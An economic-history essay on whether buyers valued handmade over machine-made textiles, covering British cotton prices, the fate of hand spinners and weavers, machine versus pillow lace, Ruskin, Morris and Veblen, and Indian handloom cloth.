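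Historians disagree about how much the price of cloth fell before 1815. Javier Cuenca Esteban estimated that cotton cloth before the Industrial Revolution cost nearly three times as much as in 1815. In Harley's table, reproduced by the University of Toronto, a piece of calico cost 35 shillings in the late 1760s and between 22 and 25 in the 1810s, so the earlier price was only about one and a half times the later one. *Factory costs, market prices, and Indian calicos* (1999), a reply to Harley, discussed the gap between the factory cost of cloth in 1779–98 and its full market price, as well as the prices of Indian calicoes. Harley's muslin prices raise a similar difficulty because they seem to be for handmade Indian cloth, which fell in price alongside British cloth. The accompanying chart labels the muslin as the East India Company's.

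The dispute matters less for the decades after 1815, when the price of calico fell from 22 shillings to 9 or 10 by the 1830s. Harley's table ends in the 1830s, but prices are unlikely to have recovered in the 1840s because power looms were still getting faster.

### Fashion, fineness and washable colours

Low prices cannot explain the first surge in sales. Imports of raw cotton nearly quadrupled between the early 1770s and the mid-1780s, but Harley's calico cost 39 shillings in 1775–79, 37 in 1780–84 and 29 in 1785–89. Imports rose partly because manufacturers were replacing linen warps with cotton ones, which put more cotton into every yard, and partly because they could legally sell all-cotton prints in Britain from 1774. Styles, in *Re-fashioning Industrial Revolution*, and Berg, in *Quality, Cotton and the Global Luxury Trade*, add that people wanted cottons for their qualities.

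Styles examines the four goods whose sales grew fastest in Britain and North America: printed cottons, cotton stockings, cotton velvets and muslins (the finest and lightest cotton cloths). All four depended on fashion. Printers had learned to fix their colours so that bright patterns survived washing. When raw cotton became very expensive in the 1760s and 1770s, makers of ordinary checks and stripes saved money by using more linen yarn and less cotton. Makers of the four fashionable goods could not do this, because their products needed either pure cotton or a fixed share of it. Styles concludes that the growing sales of these goods were the main reason to invent machines that would spin cotton better and more cheaply.

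In a surviving letter from October 1776, Margaret Cater, a gentlewoman in Bedfordshire, asked a friend in London for a piece of printed cotton. She wanted the kind "of the new manufactory", with cotton in both warp and weft instead of the familiar mixture of cotton and linen, because it was "a great deal lighter" and its colours were livelier. She mentioned neither the price nor machines, though Arkwright's machines had probably spun the warp of such a cloth.

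Berg traces this taste to India. The East India Company tried and failed to sell cheap ready-made Indian shirts as a substitute for linen ones. It did much better with printed calicoes, which it had Indian printers adapt to English taste and sold to fashionable people as something new. British manufacturers later had to compete with these goods for customers who already knew what good cotton looked like. Berg cites a study of 166 British textile improvements made between 1715 and 1800, almost half of which were attempts to make a better or different product.

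Joseph Inikori gives another account of the demand. In Styles's summary, Inikori argues that the decisive market was West Africa, where British merchants exchanged Lancashire checks for enslaved people, and that exports for this trade grew enormously in the 1750s and 1760s. Styles agrees that demand drove invention but doubts that checks were the decisive goods, since their makers could use linen instead. Joel Mokyr denies that changes in demand caused innovation across the economy. His objection is about why people invented the machines, so it could be correct even if Styles and Berg are right about why people bought the cloth.

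### Where machine-spun yarn was better

The jenny made soft thread for weft, and the water frame made hard but fairly coarse thread for warp. Crompton's mule could spin thread that was both strong and fine, and people called it the muslin wheel. Earlier British attempts at muslin had failed against Indian competition. The manufacturer Samuel Oldknow began making muslins from mule yarn in 1782 and found eager buyers in the London fashion trade. The price of a pound of fine, 100-count yarn then fell from about 44 shillings in the late 1780s to less than 8 shillings in 1800–04, even though the war had pushed up prices in general.

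According to Mokyr's figures, which Berg quotes, spinning a hundred pounds of cotton took about 50,000 hours of labour by hand in India and about 300 on a mule of the 1790s. Berg points out that Crompton meant the mule for workers' cottages and was not trying to replace the workers. Historians have tended to treat saving labour as the whole purpose of the machines.

Hand spinners kept an advantage for a time in some kinds of work. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that in Pucklechurch, Gloucestershire, machines were driving out the less skilled spinners while customers still wanted finer thread from the more skilled ones. But manufacturers paid by the pound, and a pound of fine thread is longer than a pound of coarse thread, so the spinners had to do more work for the same money. Hand weavers likewise kept weaving the better cloths until inventors had improved power looms, because the first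 commercially successful ones wove only coarse calico.

Buyers of cloth left few comments, and the best-documented complaint about quality in these trades, the one about cut-ups, came from the knitters. Manufacturers' complaints give some evidence of what buyers chose. In 1787 a delegation led by Patrick Colquhoun of Glasgow asked the government for protection from Indian cottons. The manufacturers said that some of these had recently sold for 20% less than the lowest price at which a British firm could break even, that stocks were piling up, and that their trade had stopped. They wanted protection and may have exaggerated, but their complaint makes sense only if many customers would buy handmade Indian cloth instead of British cloth when the Indian cloth was cheaper.

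### Acceptance and the price gap

The volume of cotton that people bought by the 1820s is weak evidence that they approved of machine spinning, because hand-spun cloth would have attracted only buyers whose human premium exceeded the price gap. If the price of printing calico in the early 1780s is a rough guide to what it would have cost to make the old way, the gap by the late 1820s was about 39 shillings a piece, four times the price of the machine-spun cloth. Someone willing to pay triple the machine-spun price for hand-spun calico would still have bought the machine-spun kind. The comparison is crude, partly because machines already made some of the yarn in the early 1780s and partly because hand spinners might have accepted lower pay later. But the gap would have to be several times smaller before the purchases could rule out even a large premium.

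Better evidence comes from the years when the gap was narrow. In the 1770s and early 1780s, customers such as Cater chose the new cottons over familiar mixed cloth though prices had scarcely fallen, so they must have liked the product. In 1787 customers turned to handmade imports because they were cheap. Both choices suggest that people judged cloth by its look, feel and price, and cared little either way how it was spun. The evidence does not show that they had considered the method and approved of it, since few would have known how a given yarn was spun. By the 1830s factory yarn had taken over, and a British shopper who objected to it would have had trouble finding anything else.

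### Why cheaper cloth first created jobs and later destroyed them

Rising sales created work in the mills, whatever buyers thought of machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) describes how the American cotton industry hired more people for over a century, even as machines reduced the labour needed for each yard, and then began to shed them. Output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but Americans consumed a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the industry needed more than three times as many hours of labour. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

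Bessen's explanation depends on the price elasticity of demand. In the model, competition keeps the price of cloth equal to the wage divided by output per hour. If machines raise output per hour by 1%, the price therefore falls by about 1%. Buyers take more cloth, by a percentage equal to the elasticity, while each yard needs 1% less labour. The change in employment is roughly

elasticity − 1, in per cent.

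Employment grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. For a large price cut it is easier to work with a demand curve whose elasticity stays constant:

quantity = k × price^(−elasticity),

where k is a fixed number that reflects the size of the market. If the price halves, the quantity rises by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, people buy four times as much cloth and spend twice as much on it. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy about 41% more and spend about 29% less. In Bessen's model all spending on cloth goes to wages, so at a constant wage the hours of work also double in one case and fall by 29% in the other.

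In practice, the elasticity of demand does not stay the same for two centuries, and Bessen's main contribution is to explain why it should fall. People value some uses of cloth more than others. They may be willing to pay a very high price for a first shirt but only a low one for curtains. A village might have uses for 100 yards of cloth, with values spread evenly from nothing to 10 shillings a yard. Its people would buy cloth for every use worth more to them than the price.

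| Price per yard | Yards bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 8 shillings | 20 | 160 shillings |
| 4 shillings | 60 | 240 shillings |
| 2 shillings | 80 | 160 shillings |
| 1 shilling | 90 | 90 shillings |

When the price first halves, sales triple and the amount of work rises by half. When the price halves again, sales rise by only a third and the added work disappears, because the villagers already have cloth for most of the uses they care about. Economists call such a market satiated.

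Bessen fitted a smoother version of this curve to American data and estimated an elasticity of 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995, calling the figures very rough. The curve closely follows the actual rise and fall of employment, but productivity rose steadily for almost the whole period, so anything else that changed steadily, such as taste, could produce much the same fit. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2017), the longer account, also measures cloth in yards without adjusting for quality, so it leaves out what Styles and Berg think buyers cared about. Satiation was only one cause of the later job losses. In the model, rising productivity without enough new demand accounts for 71% of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011, but only 35% of those lost after 1995, when imported clothing was taking over the market.

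A rough British comparison supports the same conclusion for the early years. Between the mid-1780s and the early 1830s, the use of raw cotton rose about seventeenfold, while the real price of calico fell to about a fifth. If the lower price alone had caused the growth, the elasticity of demand would have been about 1.7. The true figure was surely lower, because population grew, foreign markets opened and the cloth improved, but it would have to be much lower to fall below 1.

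### The hand spinners

Hand spinners lost their work despite a large rise in sales. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* estimates that spinning wool, flax and cotton by hand employed about 700,000 people in Britain around 1770, or 8% of the population. Nearly all were women, along with some children. They could spin at home between other jobs, and in seasons without farm work it was often the only paid work available. Output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Imports and use of raw cotton grew about sixtyfold over most of that time, so there was probably less spinning work even in cotton, where demand had grown most. Wool and flax spinners lost their work later, as manufacturers adapted the machines to those fibres.

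Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider compared local reports. Around 1770, the writer Arthur Young recorded spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information, and work for women was widely available. Of the 1,563 parishes that answered questions from a royal commission on poor relief in 1834, 14% had no work for women and 34% had little or only irregular work. Among the places that appear in both sources, more than 40% had reports of spinning around 1770 and none did in the 1830s, when half had little or irregular work for women.

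Farming was also in trouble in the 1830s, and its effects cannot be separated from those of lost spinning in the parish replies. Some parishes, though, named lost spinning as the reason without being asked. Allen reports that William Cobbett described the same loss in the Cotswolds in the 1820s. The blanket makers of Witney had sent wool out to the surrounding villages for spinning, and when machines took over, the women and girls there had nothing to replace that work.

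The new factories employed too few people to make up for the lost work. In the 1851 census, factory workers made up less than 1% of the population, and more than half of them were men and boys. Schneider accepts that many women must have found work elsewhere, and that nobody can say exactly how many did not.

### The handloom weavers

Men who wove cotton at first gained from the machines, though they later lost by them. More weavers were needed to turn the cheap yarn into cloth, and their number rose to almost a quarter of a million at its peak around 1810–20. In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about as much as a building labourer. At the height of what historians call the golden age of the handloom weaver, weavers earned two or three times as much, by Allen's estimate. The weaving margin in Harley's prices also rose, from 6.1 shillings a piece in the early 1780s to 10.9 in the late 1790s.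 William Radcliffe, a manufacturer, recalled in 1828 that whole families had brought home 40 to 120 shillings a week.

The decline began because high pay drew many more people into weaving and blockades after 1805 cut off their foreign customers, not because of power looms. The margin had fallen to 5.0 shillings by 1806–10. It recovered when Continental markets reopened, then fell again after Waterloo. Harley finds that power weaving did not start to reduce it seriously until the mid-1820s.

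Allen argues that the weavers' years of good pay helped bring about the power loom. William Horrocks's loom of 1803 managed about 35 picks, or passes of the shuttle, a minute after allowing for stoppages, while a good hand weaver managed 65. It could compete because mills ran it for longer hours, paid women less than hand weavers earned, and used a new machine for preparing the warp that let one woman and an assistant mind two looms. Allen calculated that if weavers had earned only a labourer's wage in 1800–14, a piece of printing calico would have cost 249 pence instead of 279, and a power loom would have needed about 64 picks a minute to break even, a speed that inventors did not reach until about 1822.

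The calculation relies on reconstructed costs for a model mill, but events in Ireland support it. Ulster's linen weavers still worked by hand in the 1840s, although power looms needed only small changes to weave linen. Manufacturers there started buying power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had pushed up wages. If hand weaving had survived because customers preferred hand-woven linen, higher wages would not have been enough to end it.

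English cotton weavers had no such delay. Their wages collapsed in the 1820s and their numbers fell soon after. By mid-century a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver.

Weavers also bought cotton, so they benefited from lower prices, but they lost far more than they gained. A piece of calico cost between 18 and 27 shillings in the first decade of the century and about 10 by the late 1820s. If a weaver's pay fell by 15 shillings a week over the same years, the weaver would have had to buy roughly one to two pieces every week for the cheaper calico alone to make up for the lost wages.

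## Machine-made lace and the Arts and Crafts movement

Calico buyers had little reason to care how the yarn was spun, but lace buyers had good reason to care whether their lace was made by hand. Lace was decorative, and most of its price used to come from the hours of skilled handwork in it, so a woman who wore a lot of it was displaying wealth. If buyers were going to refuse any textile because a machine had made it, lace was a likely candidate.

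Most English lace was pillow lace. The maker pinned a pricked pattern to a hard cushion and twisted dozens or hundreds of threads around the pins, each thread wound on its own bobbin. Dealers gave out the work to women and children in Devon, especially around Honiton, and in the south-east Midlands. At the end of the seventeenth century, £5 worth of thread made about £100 worth of lace, according to *The English Pillow Lace Industry* (Spenceley, 1974).

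### Heathcoat's machine

Nottingham knitters had been making a kind of lace on adapted stocking frames since the 1760s. It consisted of loops instead of twisted threads, and much of it unravelled when a thread broke. In about 1809 a framework knitter tried to sell some to people who had bought machine lace before. They did not want any more, and said they would sooner pay 7 shillings a yard for Buckinghamshire lace than sixpence for the knitter's. These buyers refused machine lace at a fourteenth of the price, but their objection was that it fell apart. The story comes from the parliamentary inquiry of 1812, when the knitters wanted a ban on lace of this type, so the witness had a motive for telling it.

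John Heathcoat, a Leicestershire framesmith, found a better method by watching a pillow lacemaker at work. Some threads ran more or less lengthwise, while others travelled diagonally across the lace and back. Heathcoat stretched the lengthwise threads between rollers as a warp. Flat, thin bobbins carried the diagonal threads around the warp threads, twisting them together. When the net came off the machine, the warp slackened and the six-sided mesh of pillow lace appeared. Knitting Together's *John Heathcoat 1783-1861* dates the patent for this bobbin-net machine to 1808 and the patent for an improved version to 1809. Heathcoat's first machine made 1,000 meshes a minute, compared with about five for a lacemaker. These early machines made only plain net, which women embroidered by hand.

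Heathcoat set up a factory at Loughborough with Charles Lacy, apparently the man a Luddite poster had accused of making a fortune from "fraudulent" net. In 1816 attackers wrecked its 55 frames. The Victorian Web gives the number as 37, but Spenceley also gives 55. According to Grace's Guide, people thought the attackers were former Luddites paid by rival lace makers in Nottingham. A court assessed the damage at £10,000, but Heathcoat refused to spend the money in Leicestershire and never received it. He had already bought a mill at Tiverton in Devon, where he employed more than 1,500 people by 1821. The raid did not hold back the trade for long. By 1818 the trade had over 690 bobbin-net machines, and by 1833, ten years after Heathcoat's patent ran out, it had about 5,000.

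William Felkin, a lace manufacturer who wrote a history of the trade, recorded the price of a square yard of finished plain net.

| Year | Price |
|---|---|
| 1813 | 40 shillings |
| 1818 | 20 shillings |
| 1824 | 8 shillings |
| 1830 | 2 shillings |
| 1836 | 10 pence |
| 1850 | 4 pence |

Net in 1850 cost one 120th of what it had cost in 1813. Felkin did not adjust for the cost of living, which also fell, but much less. The price of printing calico fell to a fifth of its earlier level over a period of about the same length.

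The Devon women who had made net by hand lost their work almost at once, and within about twenty years hardly anyone knew how to make it. Spenceley doesn't mention any pillow lacemakers attacking machines. At Aylesbury, apparently in the 1820s, they marched behind a band with a "lace queen" working at her pillow on a carriage. Their banners read "support pillow lace" and "down with the machine stuff". The Nottinghamshire knitters had addressed their demands to employers, but these women were also appealing to customers. In an 1829 letter to *The Times*, one writer similarly asked every respectable woman to use a little English handmade lace, but blamed the Nottingham machines less than the fashion for foreign lace.

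### When nobody could tell

Machines could not copy elaborate patterns well until the 1840s. In 1841 Hooton Deverill found a practical way to control a lace machine with a Jacquard, a device that follows a pattern punched into a chain of cards. Pins passed through the holes in each card, and where there was no hole, the card pushed the pin and shifted a particular set of threads. Within a few years manufacturers could imitate almost every known kind of handmade lace. An expert could still find differences, such as the thick threads outlining the pattern, which lay flat on the underside of machine-made lace but stood out on both sides of pillow lace. But by 1865 the lace historian Fanny Bury Palliser was warning that even a practised eye would have trouble telling the two apart, as Hopkin notes in *Literary visions of craft and cooperation in the European handmade lace revival*.

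Guise-Richardson argues in *Art and Artifice* that machine-made lace changed what lace meant. Most middle-class women accepted that it was artificial and wore it anyway, because it let them appear to be of higher rank. Between 1830 and 1880, lace went from a kind of jewellery to an ordinary textile, since people could no longer judge a woman's wealth by the amount or quality of lace she wore. Makers of handmade lace increasingly kept to fixed regional designs, partly so that buyers could recognise it as handmade.

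If this is right, part of the human premium for lace depended on what other people could see. Let w be the extra amount a buyer would pay for handwork even if nobody else knew about it, s the amount she would pay for others to recognise her lace as real, and q the chance that they do. Then

human premium = w + q × s.

Suppose that w is 2 shillings a yard and s is 10 shillings, and that handmade lace costs 7 shillings a yard more than machine lace. If onlookers recognise handmade lace nine times in ten, she will pay a premium of up to 11 shillings, so she buys handmade. If better imitations reduce that to four times in ten, her maximum premium falls to 6 shillings and she buys machine-made, even though she likes handwork as much as before and the price gap has not changed.

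The richest buyers did not follow this pattern at first. In 1855 the jurors of the Paris Exhibition reported that wealthy people had never wanted handmade lace so much, although machine lace cost about an eighth as much. Some women wore only hand-worked trimmings as a sign of gentility, because anybody could now afford machine-made ones. British imports of handmade lace rose from less than £49,000 in 1860 to almost £384,000 in 1871. The end of the import duty in 1860 and a general craze for lace explain some of the increase, and the war in France may have distorted the 1871 figure. Still, the trade was large for something made by hand thirty years after Deverill's machine. Perhaps q stayed high within a small social circle, where women knew each other's incomes and dressmakers, long after strangers could no longer tell the difference.

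Imports had dropped to about £70,000 by the end of the 1870s, which fits Guise-Richardson's dates better. Some customers still wanted real lace but could not identify it. *The Times* claimed in 1904 that London shops sold many yards of machine lace as real every year. A good flounce, or deep frill, of real lace then cost ten or twelve times as much as the imitation.

### Royal orders and the end of the trade

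Spenceley used the census to estimate how many women and girls made pillow lace in the main English lace counties.

| Year | All main counties | Devon |
|---|---|---|
| 1851 | 32,819 | 3,488 |
| 1861 | 29,346 | 3,947 |
| 1871 | 24,958 | 2,779 |
| 1881 | 14,134 | 1,014 |
| 1891 | 3,945 | 424 |
| 1911 | 1,825 | 443 |

The true numbers were probably higher, because the census gave most lacemakers no occupation (Bourke, 2008, *‘I Was Always Fond of my Pillow’*). The decline and its timing are still clear enough. The trade kept three-quarters of its recorded makers until 1871, then lost most of them in twenty years.

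Royal orders helped the Devon makers. After they petitioned Queen Adelaide in 1829, she ordered a dress decorated with flowers whose initials spelled her name. In 1839 more than 200 people at the village of Beer worked from March to November on lace for Queen Victoria's wedding dress, an order worth £1,000. The manufacturer then destroyed the designs to keep the dress unique, according to a newspaper report in TRC Leiden's *Queen Victoria's Wedding Lace*. Society ladies copied the Queen, and by the mid-1840s Honiton edgings were selling in London for up to 10 guineas a yard.

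Both queens wore machine-made lace as well as handmade. Spenceley describes both dresses as appliqué, with handmade flowers sewn onto machine-made net. Adelaide also wore machine-made silk lace to a ball, and Victoria wore a dress of Nottingham lace to a state reception in 1848. Adelaide was trying to get the court to buy British goods instead of French ones, and Nottingham and Honiton lace were both British. Royal support continued into the next century. Historic UK's *Honiton Lace* reports that Queen Alexandra's request for British goods at Edward VII's coronation brought the makers valuable orders.

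For some decades lace dealers stayed in business by selling styles that machines did not yet copy. In the 1850s they often sold a coarse, geometric "Maltese" lace, but by the early 1860s machines were making close imitations of that too. The American Civil War then ruined an important export market, and Belgian handmade lace took more of the market at home.

Buyers were only partly responsible for the decline. Elementary schools drew girls away from the lace schools, where many had started at about six years old, and young women came to prefer domestic service because lacemaking paid so little. By the 1890s too few skilled makers remained for the English trade to supply all the customers for expensive lace. Dealers had also damaged their reputation by selling hasty work. In 1888 a Home Office inquiry into the Honiton trade heard that fine lace in a new pattern would sell under a foreign name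 but not as Honiton. The same inquiry found 60 lacemakers at Beer, where there had been 400 in the 1860s. Papers Past's *Makers of Lace*, a newspaper item from 1933, reported about 15.

Elsewhere in Europe, charity created new demand for handmade lace. On Burano, an island near Venice, a countess opened a lace school after a freezing winter in 1872 left the fishermen without a living. By the end of the century it employed 800 women and girls. Hopkin argues that customers valued Burano lace partly because buying it supported the deserving poor. Other patrons sent customers portraits of the women who made the lace, or taught customers the small signs that set it apart from machine work. The buyers included queens and a pope, so rank still played a part, but wanting to help the maker is also a reason to pay a human premium.

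### Ruskin and Morris

The lace revivals were part of the Arts and Crafts movement, a wider attempt to bring back handwork. Designers and workshops in Britain formed the movement in the 1880s, and Americans soon took it up. Many of its ideas came from *The Nature of Gothic*, a chapter in the second volume of John Ruskin's *The Stones of Venice* (1853). Arts and Crafts Tours quotes the designer William Morris as calling the chapter "one of the very few necessary and inevitable utterances of the century".

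Ruskin argued that people can learn to work as precisely as tools, but that doing so takes all their attention and leaves none for thinking. An employer who wants workers to think therefore has to accept their mistakes. Ruskin saw the rough, uneven carving of Gothic cathedrals as evidence that the masons had been free to invent, and the perfect finish of Victorian furnishings as evidence that their makers had not. This is why he linked beauty to imperfection. Guild of St George's *A new world on which the world should travel* explains that Ruskin wanted no two panels or carved ornaments on a building to be the same, because slight differences showed that someone had made them by hand.

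Ruskin objected mainly to mindless work, whether or not it involved a machine. The chapter's harshest example is glass beads, which workers made by chopping up glass rods by hand all day. Ruskin told young ladies that by buying beads they were taking part in the slave trade. He said customers should refuse any unnecessary article that needed no invention from its maker, never demand an exact finish for its own sake, and give up any cheapness, convenience or beauty that depended on degrading the worker. Unlike the Aylesbury lacemakers, who had asked customers to save their jobs, Ruskin asked customers to consider how the work affected the worker.

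Handmade lace fits this argument poorly. Most lacemakers followed a dealer's pattern pin by pin. A postcard for a 1910 Brussels exhibition on home work showed a 76-year-old lacemaker who earned 25 centimes for an eight-hour day, paid in bread. A follower of Ruskin had almost as much reason to refuse her lace as to refuse the beads.

Morris took the argument further in *The Revival of Handicraft* (1888). He began with a new fashion for handmade goods, which had spread even to plain ones such as hand-spun cloth and hand-knitted stockings, and asked whether it was more than nostalgia. Morris believed that medieval craftsmen had controlled their own work from start to finish. Workshops later divided it into small repeated tasks, and factories left the worker looking after a machine. He thought this had made goods uglier as well as work duller, because beauty in everyday things came from the pleasure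 people took in making them. He wrote that, as a condition of life, "production by machinery is altogether an evil", though he accepted that people would need machines for some time to reach better conditions.

Morris, a socialist, thought employers would keep choosing the most profitable method as long as they controlled production, so he did not expect shoppers to bring handicraft back. He thought that people in a free society might use machines for a while and then give many of them up because they enjoyed working by hand. He portrayed the Middle Ages too favorably, since spinning was as repetitive then as it was later. But his prediction does not depend on that history. It concerns what people would choose to make if they no longer had to earn a living from it, which sales figures do not measure.

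### What Morris's firm sold

Morris was also a shopkeeper. He and several friends founded a decorating firm in 1861, and from 1875 he ran it alone as Morris & Co. The simplest of its rush-seated Sussex chairs cost about 7 shillings, which a clerk could afford, while a large tapestry, *The Adoration of the Magi*, cost Exeter College, Oxford, 500 guineas. Morris's separate publishing venture, the Kelmscott Press, used hand presses and charged £20 for an ordinary copy of its 1896 edition of Chaucer. That was several months' pay for a labourer, but subscribers took all 425 copies before publication.

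The large commissions came from churches, aristocrats and industrialists. One customer was Isaac Lowthian Bell, a northern ironmaster, who is supposed to have found Morris pacing about his house and complaining of having to serve "the swinish luxury of the rich". Careful handwork took a long time, so if Morris paid his workers decently, most people could not afford what they made.

The firm did not always follow the principles in its founder's essays. An outside company, Jeffrey & Co., printed its wallpapers with hand-cut blocks. Thomas Wardle's works in Staffordshire printed many of its cottons until Morris opened his own workshops at Merton Abbey, south of London, in 1881. Weavers there used Jacquards, the same device that had enabled lace machines to copy handmade patterns. Morris's workers knotted the most expensive carpets by hand, but for the cheaper ones he supplied designs to manufacturers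 with power looms. Customers who bought the cheaper carpets were paying for a Morris design, not hand weaving. The firm's success therefore shows that there was a market for Morris's taste, but not how much of its income was a premium for handwork.

Other workshops had more trouble with imitators. The architect C. R. Ashbee founded the Guild of Handicraft in London in 1888 and moved it to the Cotswolds in 1902. Its products included silverware with visible hammer marks. The London shop Liberty & Co. sold silver in a similar style that a Birmingham manufacturer made largely by machine, sometimes with a hammered finish. The Guild had failed as a business by 1908, and Ashbee blamed commercial competitors as well as amateurs who did not need to live by their work. Liberty's silver was not the only cause, since the move to the country had also taken the Guild away from its customers. But the imitation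 was profitable because enough people liked the hammered look and did not insist that it be made by hand.

### Veblen's spoon

*The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), by the American economist Thorstein Veblen, argues that people buy many things to prove that they can afford waste. Handwork takes more labour than machine work, so signs of it, such as hammer marks, are evidence of expense. Buyers learn to admire these marks and come to find them beautiful, without noticing that they first admired them for the price. Veblen called this the "exaltation of the defective" and named Ruskin and Morris as its eager spokesmen.

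Veblen wrote that a handmade silver spoon worth ten or twenty dollars is no better for eating with than a machine-made spoon of the same silver, and perhaps no better than an aluminium one worth ten or twenty cents. He gave three answers to the objection that the handmade spoon is more beautiful. First, silver costs about a hundred times as much as the cheaper metal but is not much more attractive in colour or grain. Second, if the owner discovered that the spoon was a clever imitation of handwork, the pleasure of looking at it would immediately fall by 80 or 90%. Third, a cheap spoon that looked almost the same as the expensive one would gain very little from the resemblance once everyone could buy it.

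The theory also explains why buyers wanted handmade goods to be slightly rough. A very clumsy spoon would suggest a cheap workman and a perfectly regular one would suggest a machine, so the ideal flaw was small but visible. Ruskin's preference for ornaments that were never quite identical fits this description, though he gave a different reason.

Ruskin came close to agreeing with Veblen about lace. In a letter of 1874, which Spenceley reprints, he asked whether anybody would be proud of lace if machines made it so cheap that everybody could wear it. He wrote that part of its value was that not everyone could have it. But he also wrote that a good piece of lace should show that its designer had "a pretty fancy" and its maker "fine fingers". These are reasons to admire the people who made the lace, regardless of who wears it.

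The main reply to Veblen is that people may value skill and effort for themselves, just as they would rather watch a person juggle than a machine. Such a buyer would also be disappointed to learn that a spoon was an imitation, because the skill they had admired never went into it. Veblen's second answer therefore does not support his theory over this one, even if his figure of 80 or 90%, for which he offered no measurements, is accurate. His third answer is stronger, since lace did lose much of its prestige as good copies became common. For several decades before that, however, manufacturers made a great deal of money because their lace resembled handmade lace.

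### Wright's defence of the machine

The architect Frank Lloyd Wright agreed with much of what Morris said about beauty but disagreed with him about machines. In *The Art and Craft of the Machine*, a 1901 lecture in Chicago, he praised Morris for wanting simplicity and argued that machines were the best way to achieve it. Wright blamed the ugliness of factory goods on manufacturers who used machines to imitate handwork, for instance by covering furniture in cheap carving. A machine could cut and smooth wood into plain, clean shapes that brought out its grain. It also wasted so little wood that poor people could have beautiful wood in their homes, which Morris's methods had never made possible.

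By this standard, machine-made lace was a mistake from the beginning, since its inventors had spent decades trying to reproduce what a lacemaker did with bobbins. It was a great commercial success, and buyers were evidently happy with imitations, but Wright was arguing about what designers ought to do. His argument is weaker on work than on beauty. He expected machines to free people from drudgery, but a person who feeds boards into a saw all day may have no more chance to invent anything than Ruskin's bead-cutters had.

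If Wright was correct about taste, plain machine-made goods should have been able to win over people who could afford handmade ones. Veblen's theory makes that appeal harder to explain, because a plain, obviously machine-made chair doesn't show that its owner spent a lot on it, unless it has a famous designer.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Someone might prefer a handmade spoon because it is visibly expensive, because they admire the workmanship, or because they like its shape. These motives often lead to the same purchase, but they lead to different reactions when circumstances change.

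| Change | Display of expense | Admiration for workmanship | Liking for its looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer learns that the spoon is machine-made | Value falls | Value falls | No change |
| Nobody else will ever see the spoon | Value falls | No change | No change |
| Everyone learns that handmade spoons have become cheap | Value falls | No change | No change |

The most useful evidence would come from people spending their own money on handmade things for private use, or on handmade things that cost no more than the machine-made kind. Researchers would also need to separate out the wish to help a poor maker, which should depend on how much of the price the maker receives. Modern experiments with "handmade" labels can control some of these conditions. If people still paid more for handmade things they used in private, that would weaken Veblen's theory but not quite refute it, because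 he could answer that people who have learned to admire signs of expense go on admiring them when they are alone.

Victorian lace could have provided a natural test, because women wore it on underclothes as well as on collars and sleeves. If rich women bought real lace for their dresses but imitation lace for their petticoats, display was probably the stronger motive. If they bought real lace for both, they must have liked something about it besides being seen in it. Most of the sales records that might settle this are gone. Spenceley found only one surviving ledger from an English pillow lace dealer. It belonged to Rachel Read, who ran a small postal business near Bedford in the 1880s.

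## Handwoven cloth in India: survival and boycott

England's pillow lace trade had almost disappeared by 1911, but Indian handweavers made more cotton cloth in 1940 than in 1820, when British machine-made cloth was only beginning to arrive. This is probably the best evidence from textiles that large numbers of buyers will keep choosing a handmade product. India also had two political campaigns that urged people to refuse cloth, one against foreign cloth and one against machine-made cloth, and buyers responded to them very differently.

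### Cloth that power looms could not copy cheaply

The economic historian Tirthankar Roy argues in *The Crafts and Capitalism* (2020) that handmade textiles survived on a large scale where making them took a lot of skill. Between about 1820 and 1880, handloom cloth lost market share where it closely resembled mill cloth. It kept its market, and later recovered, where it had qualities that buyers wanted and machines could supply only at a high cost.

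In an earlier paper, *Consumption of Cotton Cloth in India, 1795-1940* (2011), Roy estimated how much cotton cloth came from each source. The table gives these estimates in millions of yards, with the handlooms' share of the total.

| Year | Handlooms | Indian mills | Imports | Handloom share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 1,065 | 0 | 26 | 98% |
| 1840 | 1,026 | 0 | 199 | 84% |
| 1860 | 1,035 | 0 | 825 | 56% |
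| 1880 | 677 | 122 | 1,334 | 32% |
| 1900 | 646 | 421 | 2,005 | 21% |
| 1920 | 931 | 1,563 | 1,511 | 23% |
| 1940 | 1,945 | 3,905 | 579 | 30% |

Until 1860, handweavers lost market share but wove almost as much cloth as before, because Indians mostly bought imported cloth in addition to what they already wore. Cloth consumption rose from 5.1 to 8.0 square yards per person. Handloom output then fell by a third in twenty years, but tripled between 1900 and 1940.

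The early figures are rough. Roy worked them out from the area planted with cotton, for which India had no reliable official statistics before 1880. He assumed that this area hardly changed between 1820 and 1840, so the steadiness of handweaving in those years is partly an assumption. The figure for 1900 is probably too low. Nagar (2024), in *Essays in the Economic History of India*, points out that plague in Bombay had cut yarn production that year. Using figures for 1901–02 and allowing more cloth per pound of yarn, Nagar puts handloom output at 1,144 million yards, or about 30% of the total. On this evidence, the handlooms' share fell steeply until 1880 and then stayed at around 30% for sixty years. Roy (1999), in *Handloom weaving*, also found the share roughly stable from the 1890s to the 1930s.

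Nagar explains that the remaining weavers were protected partly because the power loom's main advantage, its speed, applied only to routine work. Colours or a complicated pattern required frequent changes of weft, which slowed the machine down. A hand loom also cost much less to buy. Men commonly wore the dhoti, a wrapped lower garment that was usually plain white and easy to mass-produce. Women's saris were usually decorated, for instance with a coloured border, and so suited the hand loom. Power looms could not make jamdani, a cloth with patterns woven in on the loom, and families wanted special cloth for weddings. Many weavers also worked with fibres other than cotton. In a 1942 count, only 72% of India's nearly two million hand looms wove pure cotton. Wild silk was important in Assam, and Benares had a large silk industry.

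If buyers saw handwoven and machine-made cloth as different goods, their purchases of handwoven cloth should not have depended much on its price. Roy's estimates support this. The price elasticity of demand was 1.46 for imported cloth but only 0.14 for handloom cloth, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Roy concluded that demand for handloom cloth depended more on ritual, status, occasion and the sex of the wearer.

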